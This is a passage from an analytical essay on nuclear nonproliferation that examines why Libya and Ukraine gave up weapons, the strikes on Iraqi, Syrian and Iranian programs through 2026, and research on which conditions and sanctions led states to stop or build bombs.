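The longer record fits poorly with Vice President Dick Cheney's suggestion that Saddam Hussein's capture prompted Libya to disarm. Cheney often noted that Libya announced its decision five days after American troops caught Saddam.

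| Date | What other governments did | What Libya did |
|---|---|---|
| April 1986 | The United States bombed Libya | Continued its program in greater secrecy |
| 1992 | The Security Council imposed sanctions over the 1988 bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland | Revived the program in 1995 |
| 1999 | The Council suspended those sanctions after Libya handed over two suspects | Began secret talks but went on buying centrifuges |
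| 2001 | Bush threatened to destroy Libya's weapons if it kept them | Paid Khan for a complete enrichment plant, in late 2001 or early 2002 |
| March 2003 | The United States invaded Iraq | Offered to talk about its weapons but denied having a nuclear program |
| October 2003 | Britain and the United States seized the centrifuge parts | Admitted foreign experts |
| Mid-December 2003 | American troops captured Saddam | Tried to postpone its announcement |
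| December 18, 2003 | Blair telephoned Gaddafi | Made the announcement a day later |

Libya approached the British just before the invasion of Iraq, but fear could still have been a motive, since American troops had been gathering around Iraq for months. Gaddafi's actions as the threats grew are more telling. He bought more equipment after September 2001, and Saddam's capture made him hesitate. "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD," he told his foreign minister. He feared that confessing would give Washington the excuse it had lacked to attack him.

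Sanctions explain why Gaddafi wanted a deal. By 2003 Libya pumped half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s, and a quarter of its workers were unemployed. The Security Council formally lifted its sanctions that September, but the United States kept its own and gave Libya's weapons programs as a reason, according to the Arms Control Association. Ray Takeyh, a Middle East scholar writing for the Center for American Progress, credits containment, sanctions and diplomacy rather than the war in Iraq. His account of the motive is convincing, but most of the American sanctions dated from 1986, so they cannot explain why Gaddafi gave in that December.

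The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, she describes the program as a series of initiatives that collapsed, mainly because the Libyan state was too weak to run them. Such a program should have been easy to give up, but Saif al-Islam and Matuq both told her that they had been five years from a weapon. She considers this unrealistic, and both men had a reason to exaggerate what they had given up. Still, their government had recently spent more than $100 million on centrifuges, which suggests it did not think the effort was hopeless.

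*They Will Laugh at Us* argues that until late 2003 Gaddafi lacked confidence that disarming would save him. Early in the talks, the Libyans had asked for non-aggression pacts, but they received only less formal assurances. Bush sent a personal message, and Blair promised by telephone that both governments would respond positively. Saif al-Islam said the quiet handling of the BBC China had persuaded his father that nobody was preparing a case for war.

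This explanation fits the last rows of the table better than the others do, but it relies on what Saif al-Islam said afterwards. The seizure also proved to Gaddafi that his program had been discovered, and that alone might have made him confess. American officials said at the time that the seizure had helped pressure Libya into giving up its programs, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand*. We can't separate the two effects from the dates alone. Gaddafi had wanted an end to the sanctions for years, and by December he could no longer hide the program that kept them in place. Blair's call seems to have settled his last doubts.

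### The bombing of 2011

Libya got some of what it had hoped for. The remaining sanctions ended in 2004, according to SIPRI's *Libya’s renunciation of nuclear, biological*, and Washington restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. That June, Britain and Libya signed a joint letter promising not to threaten or use force against each other. The United States made no such written promise. The officials Braut-Hegghammer met already felt cheated, because the economy had not revived and other governments still treated them as second-class.

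In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and by mid-March his troops were closing in on the rebel city of Benghazi. The Security Council authorized force to protect civilians, and American, British and French strikes began on March 19. Rebels caught and killed Gaddafi in October.

President Barack Obama's advisers hardly mentioned the 2003 bargain when they debated whether to intervene in Libya, judging by the memoirs and interviews that *They Will Laugh at Us* draws on. A few younger staff members worried that bombing Libya might convince Iran that it needed nuclear weapons, but the group moved on. The advisers were trying to prevent a massacre and do not seem to have set out to break a promise, which the previous administration had made.

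North Korea's foreign ministry reacted at once. On March 22, it called Libya's disarmament "a mode of aggression" in which Washington had used "sweet words" about security, according to the translation in Workers World's *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*. American officials had once held up that disarmament to North Korea as a model (PRI, 2011). Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for shipping his equipment to the West in return for what amounted to candy, according to the Stimson Center.

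The State Department replied that Libya's situation had "absolutely no connection with them renouncing their nuclear program" (Hwang, 2011, *U.S. dismisses N. Korea's claim Libya's nuke abandonment led to bombings*). The department was right about the cause. A revolt led to the bombing, and without the revolt the deal would probably have held. But North Korea's argument depends only on the weaker claim that a bomb would have kept NATO away, and Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, agrees that other states would have been much more reluctant to attack a nuclear-armed Libya. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told her that one of his father's most serious worries in 2003 was that disarming would make it easier for Western powers to support an uprising.

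Whether disarmament led to Gaddafi's death depends on whether he would otherwise have had a bomb by 2011. His officials estimated that he would have had one by the end of 2008. If Braut-Hegghammer is right about the state of the program, Gaddafi would still have had only crates of parts. In that case, he gained seven years of better relations by giving up something that could not have protected him.

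Disarmament also kept nuclear material out of a civil war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The “Libya Model” and What’s Next in North Korea* quotes an anonymous South Korean who expected North Korea's leaders to threaten to use their weapons if their state collapsed, "a problem that we've been spared in Libya."

It is harder to show that what happened to Libya changed anyone's policy. 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011) predicted that anyone in Pyongyang who still favored a deal would now keep silent. That is plausible, but North Korea had left the NPT before Gaddafi disarmed and had tested two nuclear weapons before he fell. Iran accepted strict limits on its program in 2015, four years after Khamenei's remarks.

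### What Ukraine gave up in 1994

Ukraine never built a nuclear weapon, but the breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991 left it with the world's third-largest stockpile. This included about 1,900 strategic warheads for long-range missiles and bombers, though Moscow held the codes needed to launch them. Ukraine also had more than 2,000 shorter-range weapons, which went to Russia by May 1992.

Ukraine had missile factories and good physicists, and Högklint (2025), in *The Four (not so noble) Truths about Nuclear Governance*, thinks it could have turned the Soviet stockpile it inherited into a weapons program of its own. But it had no plant for making fissile material, and Russian institutes had designed and serviced the warheads. It was also a new state and nearly bankrupt. American and European governments warned that keeping the weapons would make it an outcast and put loans from the International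 Monetary Fund and the World Bank at risk.

Ukraine's leaders asked Washington for a security guarantee, but the Clinton administration would give only an assurance. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 5, 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against it unless it attacked them in alliance with a nuclear state. They agreed to go to the Security Council if anyone else threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about the commitments. The memorandum did not oblige them to fight for Ukraine. Its English text uses the word "assurances," while the Ukrainian and Russian texts use the word for "guarantees."

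The last warheads left Ukraine for Russia in 1996. Kerr notes that because Russia had its own nuclear arsenal, the IAEA had no part in checking their destruction.

Russia seized Crimea in early 2014 and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine asked for consultations under the memorandum, but Russia's foreign minister would not meet his Ukrainian counterpart. President Vladimir Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state, to which Russia had promised nothing. On February 24, 2022, he ordered a full invasion, and the next day Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against it. The United States and Britain did what the text of the memorandum required and went well beyond it by sending weapons, but they sent no troops.

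### Would the warheads have kept Russia out?

Russia tried to capture Kyiv in 2022, but no country has ever tried to capture the capital of a nuclear-armed state. Fear of nuclear war with Russia is a large part of the reason NATO has stayed out of the fighting. If Ukraine had also possessed a reliable nuclear arsenal, Putin would probably not have sent his army toward Kyiv.

It is less clear whether nuclear weapons would have protected Crimea. Russian soldiers without insignia took it in a few weeks, almost without a fight. A Ukrainian threat to destroy Russian cities in response would hardly have been credible, because Russia could have destroyed Ukraine in return. Nuclear weapons have not stopped India and Pakistan from attacking each other on a limited scale.

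The comparison also assumes an arsenal that Ukraine did not have in 1994. To get one, Ukraine would have had to spend months or years taking control of the warheads from Moscow while Russian officers were still in the country and the Ukrainian economy was collapsing. Russia would have known and had strong reason to act first. North Korea survived a similar period because it could shell Seoul and because China kept trading with it. Ukraine had no comparable protection. Kerr considers the case of limited use as a precedent because few states will inherit another country's nuclear weapons.

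### Promises that later governments can undo

Political scientists call the difficulty in both cases a commitment problem. One side gives up weapons that take years to rebuild, in exchange for a promise that a later government on the other side can quickly abandon. Once the weapons are gone, the stronger side also has less reason to keep its word. A government considering disarmament can foresee this, and it may refuse a deal that would have left both sides better off.

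A state can be attacked after disarming even if the leaders who reassured it were sincere. Blair and Bush probably meant what they told Gaddafi, but both had left office by 2011. Boris Yeltsin signed the Budapest Memorandum for Russia, and Putin inherited it. According to Högklint, Russia repeated in 2011 that the memorandum was not binding, and the United States did so in 2013, so Ukraine had heard this from both before it lost Crimea.

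Threats make the problem worse because a state strong enough to frighten another into disarming is also strong enough to attack it afterwards. *They Will Laugh at Us* therefore treats reassurance as a separate task from making threats believable. After 1986, Gaddafi was sure the United States could hurt him, but he doubted that it would stop if he gave in.

Some arrangements can partly protect a state that gives up a weapons program. An alliance with foreign troops on the ground is harder to abandon than a written promise, but no one offered Libya or Ukraine an alliance. The two sides can also exchange concessions in stages, as the United States and North Korea tried to do after 1994, though each then waits for the other to act. Or the weaker side can keep some of its capacity. Iran's 2015 agreement restricted its enrichment program without dismantling it, so Iran could expand the program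 after President Donald Trump left the agreement in 2018. Keeping some capacity protects the state making the concession, but it also preserves the latency that worried other governments.

### What has changed since 2025

Högklint argues that governments have rewarded states that build weapons and endangered those that give them up, which has led to more covert nuclear work and less interest in arms control. The argument about incentives is persuasive, but the evidence that states have responded this way is weaker, partly because the paper examines only Ukraine, Libya, North Korea and Iran. It omits South Africa and the later history of Belarus and Kazakhstan, which received assurances similar to Ukraine's in 1994 and have not been invaded.

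In Europe, Russia's invasion has mostly increased demand for protection by allies. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told Poland's parliament in March 2025 that the country should seek the most modern capabilities, including nuclear ones, and he was discussing French protection at the time. Sweden has also held nuclear talks with France. The Polish and Swedish governments also had growing doubts about the United States, so Ukraine's experience was not their only reason.

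Opinion polls are weak evidence of the effect of these cases. In 2025, about three quarters of South Koreans said they wanted their country to have its own bomb, but around 70 percent had already said so shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. North Korea's arsenal and doubts about American protection explain most of that support.

The clearest change is in what Ukraine itself will accept. Its government spent much of 2025 demanding binding security guarantees as part of any ceasefire, and President Volodymyr Zelensky has repeatedly cited the Budapest Memorandum as the reason another set of assurances would not be enough.

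## Iraq, Syria and Iran: stopping programs by force

Foreign governments bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran to stop programs that were still under way. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 and again in 2026. In Libya, by contrast, Gaddafi gave up a program that barely worked, and foreign aircraft attacked him only years later.

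| Attack | What it destroyed | What survived | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, June 1981 | A French-built reactor under IAEA inspection | The scientists, and fuel that France had already delivered | A larger, secret enrichment program |
| Syria, September 2007 | A reactor that Syria had hidden from the IAEA | Little that outsiders know of | No known attempt to rebuild |
| Iran, June 2025 and from February 2026 | Most of its known enrichment capacity | Probably most of its near-weapons-grade uranium | Inspectors lost access to almost every site |

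### Osirak and the program that came after it

Iraq bought a research reactor, known as Osirak, from France in the 1970s and installed it at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraq had joined the NPT, and the IAEA inspected the site. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Saddam Hussein wanted the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on June 7, 1981, before it had started up. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

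It is still unclear whether Osirak could have supplied a bomb. French technicians were due to work there for years, and they or the inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt to make large amounts of plutonium. But Iraq could have expelled them. Israel also knew that visitors could miss a great deal, because it had misled American scientists visiting Dimona through most of the 1960s.

*Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer's study of Iraqi sources, found that Iraqi scientists had explored their options before the raid, but that Iraq had no organized weapons program until afterwards. Saddam then released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist he had imprisoned, and put him in charge of a secret program. Jafar's team switched from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was harder for Iraq but easier to hide. One method used giant magnets to separate uranium atoms. The Americans had used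 it for their first bomb and then dropped it as wasteful, so exporters were not watching for the parts.

According to widely repeated figures, Iraq's program grew from about 400 people to 7,000. The raid can't explain all of that growth, because Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the decade and had other reasons to want a bomb.

The raid's defenders point out that Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during the Gulf War, later thanked the Israeli air force commander for making that war easier. Braut-Hegghammer accepts that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower route to a weapon, but finds that Iraq was on the threshold of one ten years later. After the invasion of Kuwait, Saddam's scientists began a crash effort to make a single bomb from reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting, including the fuel France had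 delivered for Osirak.

### Iraq's secret plants and the Additional Protocol

American planners had only two nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing of Iraq began in January 1991. Inspectors later found about twenty. Pilots had hit some of these without knowing what they were for.

In April 1991 the Security Council required Iraq, as a condition of the ceasefire, to give up its nuclear weapons material and admit inspectors without restriction. Iraq at first denied having a weapons program. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were trying to photograph trucks carrying away magnets used to enrich uranium. In September, inspectors found documents on weapons design in a Baghdad office building. When they refused to hand the documents back, Iraqi troops held the inspectors in the parking lot for four days.

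For years the IAEA had inspected the declared reactors at Tuwaitha and reported nothing wrong. Iraqi scientists had done some of the secret work there, in buildings that Iraq had not declared and inspectors did not enter. This is why the Additional Protocol later required states to describe every building on a nuclear site.

In 1993 the IAEA started a reform named Programme 93+2 because it was supposed to take two years. North Korea's false plutonium declaration had strengthened the case for reform. IAEA staff separated the measures the agency could introduce under its existing agreements, such as taking swipe samples inside declared plants, from those that needed each state's consent. The second group became the Additional Protocol of 1997.

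Iraq never rebuilt its nuclear program. American search teams concluded after the 2003 invasion that the program had ended in 1991. Bombing during the 1991 Gulf War did some of the damage. Because Iraq had lost the war, it accepted inspections and sanctions. Inspectors blew up the main surviving plants, removed the reactor fuel and kept watch until 1998, while sanctions limited what Iraq could buy.

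### The reactor in the Syrian desert

Syria secretly built a reactor with North Korean help at a remote site near Deir ez-Zor. It closely resembled North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. Israel obtained photographs of the interior and asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush declined because his intelligence agencies were sure the building held a reactor but had little evidence of a wider weapons program. Israel destroyed the reactor on September 6, 2007.

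Neither government admitted what had happened. President Bashar al-Assad's government said the Israelis had hit an unused military building, and it cleared the ruins and built a new structure on the site. Israel said nothing officially until 2018, which spared Assad pressure to retaliate. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium that Syria had never declared. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, and its board reported Syria to the Security Council.

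Nobody has found evidence that Syria tried again. It had depended on North Korea for the design, and it lacked Iraq's large staff of nuclear scientists. A civil war broke out in 2011, and in 2014 the Islamic State captured the area around the site, which is the best argument for the raid. The war might have stopped the program anyway, but possibly not before the reactor had made plutonium.

### Iran's agreement of 2015 and the American exit

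Iran bought centrifuge designs and parts from Khan's network and built an enrichment plant at Natanz, which an opposition group exposed in 2002. American intelligence agencies later judged that Iran had worked on a weapon until 2003 and then stopped, while its enrichment continued. The Security Council imposed several rounds of sanctions from 2006.

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and applied the Additional Protocol. In return, the other governments lifted sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

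Critics objected that the main limits would expire and that the agreement ignored Iran's missiles. President Donald Trump withdrew from it in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had found Iran in compliance. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent, and reaching weapons grade from there takes little further work. It also stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to its centrifuge workshops.

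On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel attacked the next day. The United States joined on June 22 with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and the fighting stopped on June 24. American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon, but Israel argued that Iran was getting so close to one that it could not wait.

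### Seventeen months without inspection

The bombs badly damaged the plants but probably not the uranium. Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent on the day the attacks began, according to a June 2026 IAEA report. This contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten of the agency's significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* says that the agency and Western governments believe most of the stockpile is intact, and that diplomats think much of it is in tunnels at Isfahan.

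In September 2025 Iran agreed in Cairo to a procedure for new inspections, and inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites. Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions that month. On November 20 the IAEA's board passed another resolution against Iran, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, two days after indirect American–Iranian talks in Geneva. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). The heaviest fighting wound down in April. In mid-June, Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum under which Iran's enriched uranium might be diluted inside the country under IAEA monitoring. Trump declared the memorandum over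 on July 8.

In its latest report, dated November 13, the IAEA repeats that it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material. The agency aims to detect the loss of highly enriched uranium within about a month, but it had been unable to check Iran's stock for seventeen months. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, a Bloomberg article in The Business Times, notes that inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025. Since the war of 2026 began, they have reached only the Bushehr power plant. The Iranian news site Tabnak, which published a Persian text of the report, correctly stresses that it does not prove that Iran has moved anything toward a weapon.

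The IAEA is most worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the 2025 war. Inspectors were due to see it for the first time on June 13, the day the bombing started. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any uranium, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. It also doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran has, because it lost access to the workshops more than four years before the strikes. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) identifies the Pickaxe Mountain tunnel complex as a possible place to rebuild.

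Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss normal inspections while Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. The IAEA says a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, though it concedes that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China have joined Iran in asking for guarantees against further attacks before inspections fully resume, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*. Both can veto Council resolutions, so the Council is unlikely to do much.

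### The bill to leave the treaty

Iran is still in the NPT, and its parliament has not voted on leaving. On September 20, 2026, the MP Hossein-Ali Haji-Deligani submitted an urgent withdrawal bill to parliament's leadership. By October, members had registered at least ten such bills, according to the Iranian agency Mehr. On November 23, the chairman of parliament's security committee said parliament would quickly pass a bill once the state decided to leave, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. The foreign ministry's spokesman said the same day that the ministry had received no such decision, according to the Azerbaijani site Vesti.az.

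The bills therefore seem to be a threat that Iran's leaders are holding in reserve. Mohsen Rezaei, who heads the Supreme National Security Council's secretariat, told Al Jazeera in September that the decision would depend on Washington's behavior. He said Iran still observed the religious ban on nuclear weapons issued by its late supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but added that "we do not know what will happen in the future." According to the Egyptian site Vetogate, another member of the security committee said that senior officials had ruled out withdrawal and that Iran should leave only if it already had a weapon.

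### One sentence at the Review Conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only if all of them agree. In May 2026 they failed to adopt one for the third time in a row, chiefly because of a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded plants.

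The sentence added little to what Iran had already promised under Article II. But it named only Iran, and "never" could suggest that Iran, unlike every other member, had lost the right to withdraw. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the draft to a decision because he saw there was no consensus.

The two earlier failures had other causes. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it had occupied. In 2026 the five recognized nuclear powers also worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text, and many other states would therefore have been unhappy even if it had passed. The treaty's obligations remain in force without an agreed document, but Viet called a third failure "disastrous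 for this regime." The next conference is due in 2031.

### Whether bombing delays a weapon

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann compared what happened to nuclear programs that were attacked with what would probably have happened without the attacks. Their cases range from the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway to Israel's strike in Syria, and include Iran's and Iraq's attacks on each other's reactors in the 1980s. They concluded that attacks had sometimes delayed a program, but that these successes would be hard to repeat.

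An earlier study by the same pair, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), suggests why such comparisons are difficult. They tested statistically what made a state more likely to attack another's nuclear facilities, or consider doing so, between 1941 and 2000. They found this more likely when the two states had fought before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies were far apart. The states that are attacked therefore tend to be those with the strongest reasons to want a bomb, so if one of them later speeds up its program, the attack may not be the cause.

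Supporters of strikes argue that delaying a program is valuable because a government may fall or a war may break out before the program succeeds, and Syria is their best example. They can also say that sanctions, sabotage and negotiation all failed to keep Iran from enriching uranium to 60 percent, and that its main plants no longer work. But the 2015 agreement had removed nearly all of Iran's enriched uranium, which the bombing did not do, though it is unclear whether the agreement would have lasted.

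Opponents of the strikes argue that governments learn from them that an inspected plant is a target and that only a weapon offers protection. Osirak and Iran's main enrichment plants were all under safeguards, while Israel and North Korea have kept their arsenals. Iran also notes that military action followed critical IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026, and accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' authority as a pretext. A government that expects such findings to lead to an attack has a reason to tell inspectors less. Iraq moved its program into hiding after 1981, and Iran has now closed sites that inspectors used to visit.

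The view that Iran should build a bomb is no longer a fringe one there. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, writes in Middle East Policy that the taboo on openly calling for a bomb is breaking down. In September 2026, 32 former officials demanded immediate withdrawal from the NPT, and Haji-Deligani called for a nuclear test. Mousavian understands their anger but thinks they are wrong, because leaving the treaty to build a weapon would invite another attack before Iran had a usable deterrent.

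His warning depends on other governments finding out in time. They could count on inspectors before June 2025, but now they must rely mostly on satellites and spies. The United States is offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

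## Which conditions separated the states that stopped from those that built

Sweden, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Libya gave up nuclear weapons or the work that might have led to them. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea built arsenals and still have them. The table compares the nine states on six conditions that might explain the difference, at roughly the time each government made its main decision.

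| State | Acute threat | Protector able to press | Dependence on trade or aid | Opposition or new government | Technical progress | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (stopped) | Moderate | No ally, but American fuel and missiles | High | Strong opposition | No source of plutonium | Only on American material |
| Argentina (stopped) | Low | None | High, with heavy debts | Elected government from 1983 | Pilot enrichment plant | None at the secret plant until 1991 |
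| Brazil (stopped) | Low | None | High, with heavy debts | Civilian government from 1985 | Small-scale enrichment | None at the secret plants until 1991 |
| South Africa (stopped) | Fading by 1989 | None | High, under sanctions | New president in 1989 | Six weapons | None on the weapons work |
| Libya (stopped) | High | None | High, through oil | None | Centrifuges that never held uranium | IAEA, which missed the program |
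| Israel (built) | High | United States, which held back | High, for arms | Little | Reactor and reprocessing plant | Guided American visits |
| India (built) | High | None | Low | New governments, same program | Reactor and reprocessing plant | None at the key plants |
| Pakistan (built) | High | United States, which held back | High, for aid | Coup in 1977, same program | Enrichment plant | None at the key plant |
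| North Korea (built) | High | China, which held back | Low, except on China | None | Reactor and reprocessing plant | IAEA, until 2002 |

Threat comes closest to separating the states that built weapons from those that stopped. All four builders had an enemy that had fought them or that they could not match alone, and of the five that stopped, only Libya was clearly in that position. But these ratings depend on judgment. Swedish officers would have called the Soviet threat acute, and changing Sweden's rating alone makes the pattern much weaker.

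Technical progress separates the two groups almost as well. Every builder had a working source of weapons material, and South Africa was the only state that stopped after it had one. This is partly circular, because states that keep going get further. Still, a program that has produced nothing is easier to cancel, because less is lost and fewer people's careers depend on it.

All five states that stopped needed foreign trade, loans or oil customers, but Israel and Pakistan also depended heavily on outsiders and built anyway. Dependence makes a government vulnerable to pressure, but other states must be willing to apply it. Three of the four builders had a patron that could have hurt them badly but cared more about something other than stopping the program. Israel's patron wanted quiet in the Middle East, Pakistan's wanted a supply route into Afghanistan, and North Korea's wanted the country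 to stay stable.

A new government or strong opposition helped in four of the five reversals. A new government was not enough in India. Morarji Desai, who became prime minister in 1977, opposed nuclear weapons but left the program intact. Inspections explain the outcomes least well. Sweden and South Africa decided to stop without them, and North Korea pursued enrichment while inspectors were at Yongbyon.

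Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and nine states can cover at most nine of those combinations. The most useful combination missing from these nine states is an acute threat and a protector pressing hard for the state to stop, as in Taiwan and South Korea.

### Taiwan and South Korea under American pressure

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, had reason to doubt the United States. In January 1968 North Korean commandos sent to kill him got close to his residence, and the United States did not retaliate. In 1971 President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 of the more than 60,000 American troops in South Korea. Park began a secret weapons program in the early 1970s and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France.

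American officials recognized the program by early 1975. South Korea ratified the NPT that April, under pressure from the United States and from Canada, which was selling it a power reactor. But Park still wanted the French plant, which the treaty did not forbid. The Americans warned that buying it would endanger the financing of South Korea's power reactors and its wider partnership with Washington. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. That May, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told his South Korean counterpart that the United States would review the whole relationship if Seoul insisted on nuclear weapons.

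The problem came back within a year because President Carter planned to withdraw all American ground troops. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) describes a mid-1977 meeting where a South Korean nuclear scientist asked the American ambassador for the same "nuclear umbrella policy" that Japan had. The ambassador was baffled, since South Korea already had a defense treaty and American nuclear weapons on its soil. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal plan. Park died in 1979, and his successor ended what remained of the weapons work, though South Korean scientists secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982.

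Taiwan faced China, which claimed the island and had tested a bomb in 1964. In 1969 Taiwan bought a Canadian research reactor of the same type as the one that supplied the plutonium for India's 1974 test. Taiwan was a member of the NPT, and the IAEA inspected the reactor. In 1976 the United States concluded that Taiwanese scientists were working on reprocessing and got Taiwan to promise to stop. The next year it made Taiwan dismantle its reprocessing laboratory.

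Taiwan resumed the work in the 1980s. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute, was reporting to the CIA, and in January 1988 he fled to the United States with his family. American officials then demanded that Taiwan shut the reactor for good. Taiwan did so within months and gave up the reactor's heavy water.

Lanoszka thinks an ally is more likely to give in when it depends on its protector's money and technology than when the protector threatens to leave. Many scholars take these cases as proof that such threats can stop a frightened ally, but he questions why a threat to abandon Park altogether would make him stop if fear of abandonment had driven him toward a bomb. He adds that South Korea's program was an easy target because it had made so little progress.

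The time needed to build a bomb partly answers his question. Park would have lost American protection at once and gained a bomb only years later, and North Korea could have attacked in between. A threat to leave should therefore become less effective as a program gets closer to a bomb. Taiwan fits Lanoszka's view better, because by 1988 the United States had no alliance left to end. It had ended its defense treaty with Taiwan eight years earlier, after recognizing China. But it still sold Taiwan weapons and fuel for reactors that supplied a large share of the island's electricity.

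Figures on alliances are hard to interpret. Of the thirty or so states that have at least considered nuclear weapons, Lanoszka finds that more than half were aligned with the United States. Five of fourteen NATO allies had considered them by the 1970s, compared with one of seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance. This doesn't mean that American protection encouraged them, because the United States tended to protect rich industrial states near a Soviet army, which had both the means and the motive to build nuclear weapons. The numbers are also so small that if one more Warsaw Pact country had considered them, that alliance's rate would have doubled.

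Lanoszka argues that allies judge a security guarantee by the troops behind it, and become interested in nuclear weapons when they expect a large withdrawal they have not agreed to. South Korea's case fits this explanation well and suggests that deterring an ally's interest is easier than ending a program once it has begun.

### Sanctions that work before a program starts

Statistics on sanctions support the same conclusion. In his book *Stopping the Bomb*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller counted 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions on a program already under way. The sanctions succeeded in only three, or about 14 percent. In a set of reviews of the book, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) discuss why he still considers sanctions a success.

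Miller (2014) had already argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they start a program. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions much more likely, so states that depended heavily on the United States decided not to start. The states that still went ahead were mostly isolated ones with little to lose, and sanctions on them usually failed. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the book's reviewers, compares this to judging a speed limit, which requires counting the drivers who slow down as well as the tickets.

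On this account, South Korea and Taiwan gave in because they had started their programs before the laws existed and had not expected punishment. Iraq and, for a time, Iran backed down because the sanctions were broader than they had expected.

Miller tested his argument on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. He has to explain a steep fall in new weapons programs. Nearly a dozen states started one between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of his work. However large the sample is, his result depends on those few decisions to start a program.

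Too much else changed in the 1970s to give sanctions all the credit. The NPT took effect in 1970, the suppliers' group first met in 1975, and the main American laws followed from 1976. Miller controlled for whether each country had ratified the treaty and still found that dependence on the United States mattered after 1976. Fuhrmann replies that the treaty may have changed the rules even for countries that hadn't joined. A statistical test could hardly separate the effect of such a change in 1970 from the effect of one in 1976, because the periods that followed overlap almost entirely.

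According to Lanoszka, American officials pressed South Korea and Taiwan quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan, so it is debatable how much other governments learned from the two cases. But the laws were public, and so was Carter's decision to cut aid to Pakistan in 1979.

Miller also argues that rewards work less well than sanctions. Andrew Coe, another reviewer, objects that France and Pakistan expected the rewards whether or not they stopped, so their cases were not a fair test. His objection seems right for Pakistan, which kept receiving American aid through most of the 1980s.

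Other scholars also give American policy much of the credit for how few states have the bomb. Levite's *Never Say Never Again* attributes the small number mainly to the political climate that the United States created. Bell (2023) lists a wide range of American successes, including the deals that kept the Israeli, South African and Pakistani arsenals out of public view. Such a list is hard to test, because an ally counts as a success whether it has a hidden bomb or no bomb at all.

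### What makes a running program stop

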